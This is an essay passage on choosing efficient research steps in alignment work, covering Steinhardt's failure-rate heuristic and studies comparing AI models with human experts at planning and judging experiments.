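A promising result can mislead when many people respond to it at once. In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, an extra month of work is worth half as much when the total amount of work is twice as large. Suppose a trial raises the chance that a method can work from 0.3 to 0.56, and the total work planned on it then grows tenfold. An extra month is now worth less than a fifth of what it was before the trial, so the next researcher may do more good elsewhere even though the method looks better.

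### Choosing the most informative step

Researchers can't make every test strong at once, so they have to decide what to try first. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) advises doing the step that provides the most information per unit of time. People tend to begin with the easy parts of a project and then lose that work if a later part turns out to be impossible.

Suppose a team wants to detect deception from a model's activations. Collecting a large set of examples would take ten days and has a 90 percent chance of success. Checking a handful of examples for a usable signal in the activations would take two days and has a 50 percent chance of finding one. The project needs both steps to succeed. If the team collects the data first, it will spend an average of 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days before it finishes or gives up. If it checks for a signal first, the average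 is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days.

For projects with many steps, Steinhardt suggests ranking them by how quickly they are likely to reveal a failure. If a step takes time t and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

λ = ln(1/p) / t.

The failure rate is about 0.35 per day for the quick check and 0.01 for collecting the data, so the check comes first. The formula assumes that a failure can become apparent at any moment during a step, while the calculation of average days assumes that it appears only at the end, so the two can disagree in close cases. Steinhardt gives the example of an easy task that takes half an hour and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The time saved favours doing the easy task first, while the failure rates slightly favour starting with the hard one. He also warns that nobody can estimate such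 probabilities very well.

Steinhardt's advice on failures fits the debate experiments. Someone who tries an idea once and fails may have tried a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out, so the failure is weak evidence against the idea. Steinhardt therefore asks why an attempt failed and looks for a reason that would rule out the whole approach. He is less keen than most people on publishing negative results that lack such a reason.

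He also recommends temporarily replacing a difficult part of a project with a version that cheats, to find out how well the project could possibly go. Researchers could have done this for autoencoders using artificial data, where they know the true features. They could have given a probe those features and checked whether it handled unfamiliar examples better than an ordinary linear probe. This would have tested Marks's objection, at least on artificial data, without requiring a better autoencoder, and it would have taken far less compute than training dictionaries for the largest models.

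### When AI agents can run the trials

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. On each of eight problems in AI research, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate coding agent ran them. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The study also had 24 human experts work under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

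Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay, so a team could run about 32 of its attempts for the cost of one by an expert.

When trials take little effort, people can test ideas they would once have dismissed. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. But the false-positive rate matters more when most ideas are unlikely to work. Suppose 1,000 ideas each have a 2 percent chance of working, and the trials are as reliable as in the earlier example. Of the 20 ideas that work, 12 look promising, but so do 196 of the 980 that don't. Only about 6 percent of the promising ideas work.

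The team could test each promising idea twice more and keep those that pass both times. If the trials are independent, about 36 percent of the remaining ideas would work, but the team would have discarded most of the good ones. Repeating an experiment with different random seeds can expose a lucky result, but if the test gives high scores for the wrong thing, every repetition will have the same flaw.

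Models may not repeat their experiments. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also combined several training runs in one experiment. People typically made one change at a time, which makes it easier to see why something worked.

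More time to think may help. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the difference could have been due to chance. It also read more widely, so even if the improvement was real, the predictions may not have caused it.

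The models also had the advantage of a clear score, which alignment researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the models had to devise their own measures of progress, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54 figure also probably understates how well the model compares with people, because the experts had not attempted the harder version.

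Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models, so the results don't show whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem itself. The newsletter Import AI (2026) said the "true question" about automated alignment research is whether machines can propose their own research directions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

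People found these judgements difficult too. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. The team reached 77 percent agreement by keeping only confident judgements about pairs with clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the answers record which ones researchers preferred rather than which would succeed. If experts disagree this much beforehand, short trials could be very useful for choosing between proposals, provided that someone can score the results. Chen and colleagues had good benchmarks for the ten failures they gave their agents, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a model far more capable than people is reporting what it knows.
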